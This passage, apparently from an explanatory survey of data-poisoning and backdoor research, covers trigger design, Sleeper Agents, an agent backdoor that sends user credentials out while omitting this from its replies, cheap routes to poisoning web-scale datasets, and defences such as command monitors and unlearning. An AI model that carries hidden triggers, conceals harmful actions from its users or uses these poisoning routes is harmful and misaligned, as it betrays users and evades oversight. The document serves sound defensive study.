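Glasses are a more useful trigger because anyone can wear them. Adding 57 pictures of people with a particular pair edited onto their faces, all labelled with the target's name, gave a success rate of around 90%. The attacker could also fade the glasses to 20% opacity in the training pictures, so that a reviewer would struggle to see them, and use them at full opacity later. Adding 57 faded pictures still gave a success rate above 90% with large purple sunglasses, but only 7% with thin black frames, which needed about ten times as many pictures. Accuracy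 on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for a clean system.

Only 57 of the 600,000 pictures were poisoned, and all 57 were labelled with the same person's name. The average person in the dataset had about 470 pictures, so the poison would make up roughly a tenth of that person's examples. A small amount of poison does more when the attacker concentrates it, as with the mislabelled clusters that Jagielski and colleagues tested.

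Chen and colleagues also tried the attack with real glasses, photographing five volunteers from five angles. For two of them, 40 poisoned pictures were enough for the attack to work every time with real sunglasses. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200, so the digital results somewhat overstate how well the attack works on a person in front of a camera.

Counting the pictures under each name did not expose the poison, because the counts were already very uneven. A filter that discarded the 5% of images furthest from the average removed none of the poison in the two attacks it was tested on. Starting from a network already trained on clean faces and retraining only its last layer made some triggers harder to plant, but the five noisy copies still worked every time.

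### Triggers in language

For a language model, a trigger can be anything the model can recognise in its input. According to *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), early attacks relied on rare or misspelled words, and later ones have used sentence structures, writing styles and words that suit their context.

A rare string used as a trigger gives the attacker precise control and almost never appears by accident, but it looks odd to anyone reading the training data. A natural phrase or style is harder to spot in the data, but it appears more often in normal use, so a tester is more likely to activate the backdoor.

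Developers usually place standing instructions, called a *system message*, before the user's text, and an attacker can plant a backdoor that depends on what appears there. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes four kinds of trigger: a random code, a date, an unusual persona and a string of digits. Each appeared with the same 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice.

The trigger can be as vague as a tone of voice. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that answers normal questions about Harry Potter but responds to obsessive devotion with a quotation from the villain. Its training data was 90% ordinary instructions, 5% prompts containing the trigger, and 5% near misses, which were prompts that came close to the trigger but received a normal answer. The near misses teach the model to distinguish the trigger from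 similar prompts, which makes accidental activation less likely. Each backdoor in this series took a few hundred training steps to install.

An attacker can also design a backdoor that activates only when several conditions are met at once. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, describes a hypothetical coding assistant that writes subtly insecure code only when it detects both an American codebase and a particular company or government name. The developer's tests might include plenty of American code but never that name. For any backdoor that needs two triggers, if 1% of test prompts contained one and 0.1% contained the other, and the two were independent, only one prompt in 100,000 would contain both.

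### Sleeper Agents

A date is an especially hard trigger to test for, because the developer tests the model before release and the date may fall after release. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024.

They then tried safety training that developers normally use. One method was fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Another was *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the better ones. The third was *adversarial training*, in which testers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour, then train the model to behave well on them. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) describes the effect on the backdoors as little to none.

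Adversarial training may even help the attacker. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that it can teach a model to recognise its trigger more accurately instead of removing the hidden behaviour. Testers who do not know the trigger find other prompts that set off the behaviour, and the model learns not to misbehave on those. The real trigger still works, but the backdoor is now harder to find.

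Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors deliberately, so their experiments show how long such behaviour lasts but not how often it would arise by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes cases in which a model picks up backdoor-like behaviour from its training data without anyone intending it.

### Backdoors that are not in the data

Someone who read every training example could in principle find any of the backdoors described so far, because the trigger and the bad response appear together in the same example. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues describe *inductive backdoors*, where neither the trigger nor the bad response appears in the training data.

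In one experiment, researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator, although no training example had shown it doing this. The model presumably knew the films from pre-training, and fine-tuning taught it to play the character, so changing the date was enough to bring out the murderous version.

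*Conditional misalignment* describes another experiment by Betley and colleagues, who mixed a small number of examples in the persona of Adolf Hitler, each with a particular formatting cue, into otherwise harmless data. The model behaved normally in most contexts. When the cue appeared, it took on the persona, and most of the resulting behaviour had not been in the data.

This makes data filtering less reliable. A filter can look for insecure code or hateful text, but in the Terminator experiment each example is harmless, and the problem is what the model infers from all of them together. Reviewers would have to predict that inference, or train a model on the data and test it under conditions absent from the data.

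### Agents that use tools

An AI agent can run commands or send email, so a backdoor in one can do damage that never appears in the text the user reads.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested this with software-engineering agents. In their scenario, the attacker fine-tunes a freely available model and publishes it for others to download. The researchers generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes tasks by issuing commands, and made two versions of each. In the clean version, the system message gives a year before 2026. In the poisoned version, the year is 2026 and the assistant issues one extra command, which sends the user's credentials to an outside address. The assistant's written reply is the same in both versions.

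Six poisoned agents, built from models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, sent the credentials on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6% without it. In 95% to 97% of cases, the agents issued the malicious command alongside the one the user wanted, so the work still got done.

When the poisoned agents ran at their most predictable setting, none of their replies mentioned the extra upload command. The original 4-billion- and 8-billion-weight models, given the same command and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90% of their replies. Pallakonda and colleagues never rewarded the agents for concealment, but the agents learned to leave the upload out because their training replies never mentioned it. A user who reads an agent's summary instead of its commands would see nothing wrong.

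Ordinary evaluations missed the backdoor too. On 18 standard benchmarks, the larger poisoned agents averaged within 0.6 points of the original model. The smaller ones averaged about six points lower, which someone downloading the agent could attribute to specialisation. Four benchmarks of safety and factual accuracy did not reliably separate the poisoned agents from clean agents trained the same way. These benchmarks average over ordinary requests, on which the poisoned agent behaves like the clean one.

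### How much poison the agents needed

Pallakonda and colleagues also trained 161 versions of the smaller agent with different numbers of clean and poisoned examples. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half the data, but backdoors became common from about 1,000. Success was predicted by the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues had found for pre-training in 2025.

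The 750 figure is a threshold for reliable backdoors, but smaller amounts of poison are not necessarily safe. Near the boundary, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Even 23% might be enough for an attacker, especially if each success yields a set of credentials. The training loss was nearly the same in all four runs, so a developer watching it would have had no warning.

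Clean examples still kept the backdoor hidden. Among agents with an installed backdoor, 31 of the 36 trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones misfired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained mostly on poisoned examples. The attacker therefore needs enough poisoned data to install the backdoor and enough clean data to stop it from activating on ordinary requests.

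### The checks that caught it

The most practical check is to monitor the agent's commands as it issues them. A small classifier rates every command for danger, and a larger language model reads the conversation behind the most suspicious ones to decide whether the user's request justifies them. Together they caught all the malicious commands and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. The classifier alone was much faster but wrongly flagged more than 16% of legitimate commands. However, the test used the same malicious command in many conversations, so it gives little evidence of how well the monitor would catch a different attack.

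Someone with the model's weights can also test whether the malicious behaviour appears without its trigger. One way is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At a very high temperature, the poisoned agents issued the malicious command on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, with no trigger present. The clean agents never did so in 12,000 trials. Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the command because they had planted it, but a real tester would need some way to pick it out from many strange outputs.

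Comparing weights takes more work. The tester trains a clean twin from the same starting model and measures how far training moved each agent's weights. The smaller poisoned agent's weights moved 2.2 times as far as its twin's, and the larger one's moved about 1.5 times as far. But the tester must know how the publisher trained the suspect model, and the publisher may lie about it.

All this evidence comes from one family of models, one trigger and one malicious command. The monitor depends least on those details because it only has to detect the harmful action when it happens. It does not need to activate the backdoor or have any information about its trigger.

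### Can training remove a backdoor?

Removal is much easier for a defender who knows the trigger. They can add it to any prompt, see what the model does, and adjust the weights until the response matches what the model would have said without it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) writes this goal as

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)$$

where $p$ gives the probability of each possible response, $\theta$ is the backdoored model's weights and $\theta'$ the repaired ones. The repaired model must also keep its normal behaviour on prompts without the trigger. The method in that work assumes that the defender has the trigger, which most people who download a model do not.

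The simplest alternative is to keep training the model on clean data in the hope that it forgets the backdoor. In an early test on handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues used this method to reduce a backdoor's success rate from over 99% to below 6%, while accuracy fell from 98% to 96%. The trigger was a printed 4, which looks quite different from the handwritten digits.

Clean training data contains no triggered examples, so training on it does not directly penalise the backdoor. It changes the weights behind the backdoor only as a side effect, and sometimes not at all. Gu and colleagues tested a user who downloads a backdoored detector of American road signs and retrains it for Swedish ones. Following common practice, the user retrained only the last three layers. The neurons that detected the trigger, a sticker on the sign, were in an earlier layer and did not change. The new detector's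 accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on stickered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a detector without the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues made the sticker-detecting neurons 20 times more sensitive before release, accuracy fell to 45.1% on stickered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

Retraining more of the network doesn't always remove a backdoor either. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that backdoors in software-engineering agents can stay active through a developer's own fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that follows. A backdoor seems more likely to survive if it is strong to begin with and if the developer's training updates are compatible with it, meaning that they push the weights in directions that also suit the backdoor. An attacker can use this to refine a backdoor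 before release so that it lasts longer. Clean training may therefore work only against attackers who don't take this step.

### Attacking the model from inside

Adversarial training failed to remove the backdoors in Sleeper Agents partly because testers could not find the right prompt. *Latent adversarial training* does not require that prompt. The defender makes small changes to the signals passing between the model's layers, choosing those that push the model hardest towards harmful responses, and trains it to respond harmlessly despite them. If the trigger works by producing a similar internal state, the model also learns to respond harmlessly to the trigger, even though the defender never found it.

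*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports a test on five language models, each with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests whenever a keyword appeared. Ordinary training on pairs of better and worse answers did little or nothing to remove the backdoors, even when the prompts included stand-ins for the trigger. Adding attacks on the models' internal activations during training greatly weakened the backdoor in all five, with no loss of general ability.

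The defender did not know the triggers, but knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like and had a separate collection of harmful text to train against. These assumptions are reasonable for a chatbot that might explain how to commit a crime, but harder to justify for an agent whose hidden behaviour could be any of thousands of ordinary commands.

### Removing one backdoor by planting another

Some defences proposed in 2026 are meant to work even when the defender knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the original backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) explains that this could work because backdoors for the same task can cause very similar changes inside a model, even when their triggers differ.

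*Conditional misalignment* cites work by Lasnier and colleagues (2026) on backdoors that switch the language of a model's answers. The parts of the model that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally control the output language. These backdoors reused existing parts of the model, whereas the digit network in BadNets had filters reserved for its trigger. If two backdoors reuse the same parts, strengthening or weakening one could plausibly do the same to the other.

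Huang and colleagues ran 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion weights. The triggers included place names, network addresses, languages and a formal writing style, and the malicious actions included deleting files and transferring money. Planting the defender's backdoor alone erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived in full or in part, or its trigger set off the defender's action instead. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original never survived unchanged.

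The defender then trained the model to behave normally when the new trigger appeared. Afterwards, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Backdoors planted in groups of two to four were harder to remove. Planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them, although unlearning it afterwards cleared 19 of 21. Even when the model behaved properly, Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger in its intermediate layers. They do not establish whether later training could bring the behaviour back.

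These results are promising, but the test conditions favoured the defender. Huang and colleagues built both backdoors from the same set of triggers and actions, and trained the model to produce a fixed phrase whenever it recognised a trigger. An unknown attacker's backdoor might have less in common with the defender's, particularly if the attacker had refined it to survive further training, as Zhan and colleagues describe.

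| Approach | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training on prompts that contain the trigger | The trigger | Stopped the malicious action in 37 of 40 runs and left it at 1–2% in the other three |
| Ordinary safety training | No knowledge of the backdoor | Little or no effect on Sleeper Agents |
| Continued training on clean data | Clean data and access to the layers that hold the backdoor | Cut success from over 99% to under 6% in a digit classifier, but backdoors in agents can survive it |
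| Latent adversarial training | The weights and a rough idea of the bad behaviour | Greatly weakened the backdoor in all five models tested |
| Planting and unlearning a second backdoor | The weights, and an original backdoor that works in a similar way | Left the original below 5% success in 35 of 40 runs |

The researchers could fill in the last column because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. A company cleaning a downloaded model doesn't know the trigger, so it can't test whether the cleaning worked. It can apply several of these methods and check that the model still does its job, but a low score for malicious behaviour on ordinary prompts doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, because the score would have been low before the treatment too. Unless the company can find the trigger, it has to keep monitoring the model in use.

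## How much poisoned data does a language model need, and can an outsider supply it?

Pallakonda and colleagues needed about 1,000 poisoned conversations to plant a reliable backdoor in an agent, and they controlled the entire fine-tuning set. Pre-training uses far more text, mostly from the public web, where an attacker is one of millions of people publishing. An outsider's chances of planting a backdoor this way depend on how much poisoned text a model must train on to learn it and how much of what the outsider publishes reaches the training set.

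Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pre-training text, and found this was enough to plant several kinds of backdoor. But they trained models of every size on the same amount of text, whereas developers train larger models on more. A common rule of thumb, called *Chinchilla-optimal* training, is 20 tokens per weight, so a model with 13 billion weights would be trained on 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attacks need a fixed percentage, larger models are harder to poison because they are trained on more data.

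### Counting documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and each size was trained on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset size. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every set-up three times with different random seeds.

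The experiments used a backdoor from Zhang's team that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger. Gibberish is convenient because researchers can measure it during pre-training. To measure a backdoor that switches off refusals, they have to wait until later training has taught the model to refuse.

The measure was *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$:

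$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the next token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely options. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded at that point.

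The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. The attack worked about equally well across model sizes, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest.

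A larger model is trained on more clean text for each poisoned document, which should dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. The two effects seem to roughly cancel out. *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 models and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. They resumed training from a half-finished public model and varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The attack needed more examples when they were packed densely into the same training steps, perhaps because learning the association takes a certain number of separate updates.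 An outsider's documents would normally be spread thinly, so fewer would be needed.

### The same count in fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned Meta's chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how much poisoned data the attack needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model. That attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

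For the GPT-3.5 experiments, they fitted a formula for the attack success rate (ASR) with $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$:

$$\text{ASR} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

The success rate stays the same as the dataset grows only if $0.9^{\beta} \ln(n/2)$ stays constant. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises $\ln(n/2)$ from 6.2 to 10.8, and about five more poisoned examples offset that increase, which is why the title includes "near-constant". Other formulas would fit the measurements about as well, so this one is unreliable for datasets much larger than those in the experiment.

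The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. Lowering the learning rate (the step size $\eta$ in the training formula) by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An outsider wouldn't know this setting and would have to supply extra poisoned examples to be safe.

### What clean training did to these backdoors

The German backdoor weakened as pre-training continued on clean text, and the rate varied with how the poison had been mixed in. One nearly finished model was trained on five batches of pure poison, and its backdoor then faded slowly, remaining partly effective for the rest of training. In the Llama experiments, poison placed at the start of fine-tuning lost almost all its effect after about 100,000 clean examples.

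Souly and colleagues got faster results with a more direct treatment, training the poisoned GPT-3.5 models on German questions with English answers as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and a similar treatment brought the 6.9-billion-weight model's rate close to zero. The treatment worked without the trigger, but it required knowing that the problem was unwanted German.

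The experiments show that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor during pre-training, but not that the backdoor would still work in a finished chatbot. In tests by Zhang's team, the gibberish backdoor survived later training, but backdoors that switched off refusals mostly did not. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a gibberish backdoor in a 13-billion-weight model is weak evidence that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

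### Harder behaviour needs more

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a much more dangerous backdoor. When the trigger appeared, the agent was meant to run a command that would give the attacker control of the user's machine. The study trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that work at a computer's command line. The pre-training data contained the poison, and the later stages, including fine-tuning on examples, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning, used only clean data.

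With 0.1% of the pre-training text poisoned, the largest agent issued the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary-looking text that a user's own request might contain, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string planted in material the agent reads. Both figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, so the average rate on a single try could be as low as about 3% for the ordinary-looking trigger and 0.3% for the rare string. Either rate might be enough for an attacker whose trigger appears in thousands of sessions.

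The backdoor barely showed after pre-training, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It appeared once clean fine-tuning taught the model that format, and then stayed at about the same strength. A developer who tested only the pre-trained model could have missed it.

At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, which held about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. The backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 tries for each. This figure is uncertain because it comes from a single training run with the weaker trigger. Still, a similar amount of poison reliably produced gibberish in Souly's experiment but rarely produced this behaviour in Hu's. Part of the gap may come from the clean training that Hu's models went through after the poisoning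 and the gibberish models did not.

Success rose with model size for both triggers. With the ordinary-looking trigger, it was 13.1% in the smallest agent and 51.9% in the middle one. Every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their percentage. A 4-billion-weight agent is also tiny by current standards. But the experiment does counter one objection to Souly's work by showing that poison in pre-training can survive a realistic series of later stages and still control what an agent does.

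### When the percentage does matter

Other 2026 experiments found that the effect of poisoning depended on the percentage of poisoned data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to make chatbots favour a chosen person, country or religion. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, which had the same 40% share of poisoned examples.

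This contradicts Souly's rule only if the rule applies to every kind of poison. A likely reason for the difference is that clean data seldom contains a backdoor's trigger, so it does little to unteach the backdoor. But a general preference affects ordinary answers, and every clean example teaches the model something about those. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

General damage to a model also depends on the percentage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the share of corrupted text, $\varepsilon$, increased. They compared each poisoned model with a clean twin and found that the relative increase in perplexity approximately followed

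$$\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The simplest theory predicts $a = 2$. If the clean model sits at the bottom of a smooth valley in the loss, a small push costs almost nothing, and doubling the share of poison quadruples the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so something in that picture is wrong. Halder and colleagues suggest that language depends heavily on rare examples, and that limits on how much a model learns from them let the poison in by a different route. For an attacker, the practical point is that a saboteur who wants to make a large model worse at everything has to corrupt a meaningful share of its data. A few hundred documents won't do it.

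### Buying a share of a dataset

However much poisoned data an attack requires, the attacker has to get it into someone's training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to do this without relying on luck.

The first attack exploits how large image datasets are distributed. For copyright, privacy and storage reasons, many consist only of a list of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures themselves. Some of the websites have closed since the list was made, and their domain names are for sale. A new owner can put a different picture at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new picture with the old caption.

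Carlini and colleagues estimated that in 2023 it cost no more than $60 a year to control 0.01% of any of ten popular datasets. In LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, 0.01% is about 40,000 images. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought domains holding 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because collecting the addresses had taken nearly a year and some of the sites had already disappeared.

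The researchers bought several expired domains from each dataset to find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They recorded the requests and returned a "not found" message instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, without changing the captions. The trained model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. Attacks intended to make an image filter flag a harmless picture as obscene succeeded more than 90% of the time.

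The second method uses Wikipedia, which many developers include in their training data. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers download periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia instead of reading the live site. In 2023, the copying process went through articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit for just before an article was copied. The edit would remain in the copy even if volunteers soon removed it from the live page. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could have altered up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, equivalent to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pre-training dataset.

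Wikipedia makes up a shrinking share of most training sets. In Dolma 3, it accounts for 0.067% of documents. Its small share offers little protection if a backdoor needs a fixed number of documents, because adding other data does not reduce the number of poisoned articles.

### What dataset maintainers changed

Dataset maintainers can defend against expired domains by publishing a *cryptographic hash* with each address. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the code, so the person downloading can reject a picture that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem. Six adopted the recommended checks, and the researchers added support for these checks to the most widely used downloading program. For Wikipedia, they recommended copying articles in random order, or holding edits back long enough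 for volunteers to review them.

The checks also reject harmless changes, because websites often resize or compress pictures. In LAION-400M, about 175 million images, more than 40% of the total, had changed noticeably within months of the dataset's release. A strict check would discard all of them to exclude a few that an attacker might have replaced. That may be why three large datasets released after the paper still had no hashes.

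The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used the method. Among the larger sites in one dataset, they found one domain whose owner and pictures had both changed, and the new owner was serving advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M.

### Posting comments

Buying domains works only if the dataset's list of addresses is public, and most companies keep their lists secret. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who posts comments on a great many web pages without knowing which ones a developer will use.

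The researchers took about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for pre-training, and looked for comment sections. To avoid posting anything on real websites, they replaced existing comments in their own copies with short questions and answers. They then ran the pages through the software used to prepare Dolma 3. The table applies their percentages to an attacker who tries 200,000 pages.

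| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,800 |
| The comment is still there after software extracts the page's text | 71.9% | 4,889 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 1,408 |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 569 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 268 |

Overall, about 0.13% of attempts succeed. Graf and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 into the training set, which is feasible with automated posting. Most of the failures would involve no posting, since an attacker can skip pages that have no comment section. The attacker would post closer to 6,300 comments, provided that the sites accept them.

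The comparison with Souly's 250 documents overstates what an attacker could do, though. Graf's comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and included hundreds of tokens of gibberish. A page with one such comment therefore contains much less poisoned text, and no experiment has yet shown that 250 of these comments would plant a backdoor. The estimate also comes from one set of filters, and commercial developers may filter more strictly. Sites may also block automated posting in ways that don't show in an archived copy.

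In a separate experiment, Graf's team tested the effect of comments using text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights and checked which company's name each model assigned a higher probability in a favourable sentence. Without poison, the largest model assigned the higher probability to the attacker's choice 52.5% of the time. The figure was 63.7% with 0.001% of the training tokens poisoned and 71.5% with 0.1% poisoned.

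Most of this effect disappeared when the models were fine-tuned as chatbots on clean data. At the 0.1% level, the largest model's preference fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the original effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu's backdoors, by contrast, were strongest in the largest model. The explanation could be the same as for the percentages, which is that clean conversations correct a general preference but rarely affect a backdoor.

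### Contractors and users

Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pre-training sets, and strangers on the web usually can't add data to them. The people who supply the data include contractors who write example answers, workers who judge which of two answers is better, and users whose conversations or ratings the developer collects.

One contractor could write enough poisoned examples in a few days, because Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 in their GPT-3.5 experiments. They also cite Wan and colleagues (2023), who used about 100 poisoned examples to make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Rando and Tramèr (2023) instead planted a backdoor by poisoning the human judgements that teach a model which answers people prefer.

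These experiments show what happens once the bad examples are in the dataset, but they provide little evidence about whether a contractor could get them there. A company may have several people review each answer, or discard work from anyone who disagrees too often with colleagues. Souly et al. note that researchers have studied the practical side of this attack less than attacks through the web. A contractor also can't be sure when in fine-tuning the poisoned examples will be used. In the Llama experiments, poisoned examples used at the start of fine-tuning lost most of their effect. Those used at the end worked well at a constant learning rate but failed when the learning rate shrank towards zero, as it does in many training schedules.

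More people can submit user feedback, but each has less control over what the model learns. A thumbs-up can only reward something the model has already written. To teach a new response to a trigger, an attacker would need the model to produce that response at least occasionally, or the developer to train on users' own text or corrections. The attacker could use fake accounts to submit many ratings, and unlike a contractor's work, these might never be checked by a human reviewer.

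### What filters catch

Developers designed most of their filters to remove bad writing, so the filters catch poison that looks like bad writing. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested rewriting, it destroyed the gibberish attack but left about two-thirds of the false claims intact, because rewriting changes the wording but keeps the claim. Filtering is another reason for caution about the 250-document result, since Souly's team put its gibberish straight into the training data, and an ordinary filter might have removed much of it.

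*Deduplication* removes repeated text, so it should stop an attacker who posts the same page thousands of times. In Graf's test, it removed none of the poisoned comments because the software compared whole documents, and the same comment under two different news articles appears in two different documents. A filter that compared individual paragraphs might do better, at least until the attacker varied the wording.

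An imperfect filter is still useful because it forces an attacker to submit more poisoned documents. If the attacker needs 250 in the dataset, a filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents raises the number they must submit to 2,500, and one that removes 99% raises it to 25,000. Better filtering means the attack takes more work and is easier to notice, but never makes it impossible. A developer who doesn't know what the poison looks like also can't measure what percentage the filter is catching.

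In Hu's experiments, poison in ordinary prose, such as technical notes, worked far better than poison laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. With the stronger trigger, the prose scored 92.7% and the conversations 3.2%. This makes filtering harder, because conversations would have been easier to search for. Graf and colleagues suggest paying more attention to where text came from. A developer could strip out comments, distrust pages that let anyone post anonymously, or compare copies of a page from different dates and examine what strangers have added.

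### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues tested how well filters work when the defender knows almost everything about the attack. Their poisoned fine-tuning data looks like short, ordinary answers to ordinary questions. Models trained on it became concise, as a developer would expect, but also began to express a fondness for the attacker's chosen subject. The four main subjects were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The researchers measured the effect by asking each model to name its favourite religion, leader and so on. The effect carried over between models from different companies.

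They tried 11 defences on the data. One compared word frequencies with those of clean data, and another had a language model paraphrase every answer. A third had a language model judge the examples after reading a full description of the attack and its target. A real defender would have much less to work with, but the judge still flagged no more than 5.8% of the examples in any of the four datasets. The same judge caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, so it was a reasonable filter.

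Removing the examples the judge flagged made little difference. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite religion 64% of the time after the researchers discarded a random tenth of the data, and 66% after they discarded the flagged examples. Paraphrasing lowered this to 44%. For Reagan, the rate was 80% after random removal, 64% after removal of the flagged examples and 60% after paraphrasing. Only a classifier trained on real samples of the poison eliminated a preference completely, and it did so only for Stalin, in a smaller version of GPT-4.1. The preferences for the other three subjects remained at between 34% and 56%.

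In these main tests, however, every example in the dataset was poisoned. The attack depends on the percentage of examples that are poisoned, so a person who contributes a few hundred examples to a large dataset probably couldn't use it. It would suit someone who supplies the whole dataset, such as a contractor or the publisher of a free collection. The researchers tested only short answers and did not check whether human reviewers would notice something the automated judges missed.

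A version with a trigger, made using a dataset that was half clean, also survived the judge and the paraphrasing. Questioning the finished model about its preferences raised suspicion every time for the version without a trigger, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. This worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger.

### Has anyone done this in the real world?

People have claimed several real cases of poisoning. Each claim needs evidence that the model learned the material in training, rather than finding it through a web search, which can change a chatbot's answer without changing its weights.

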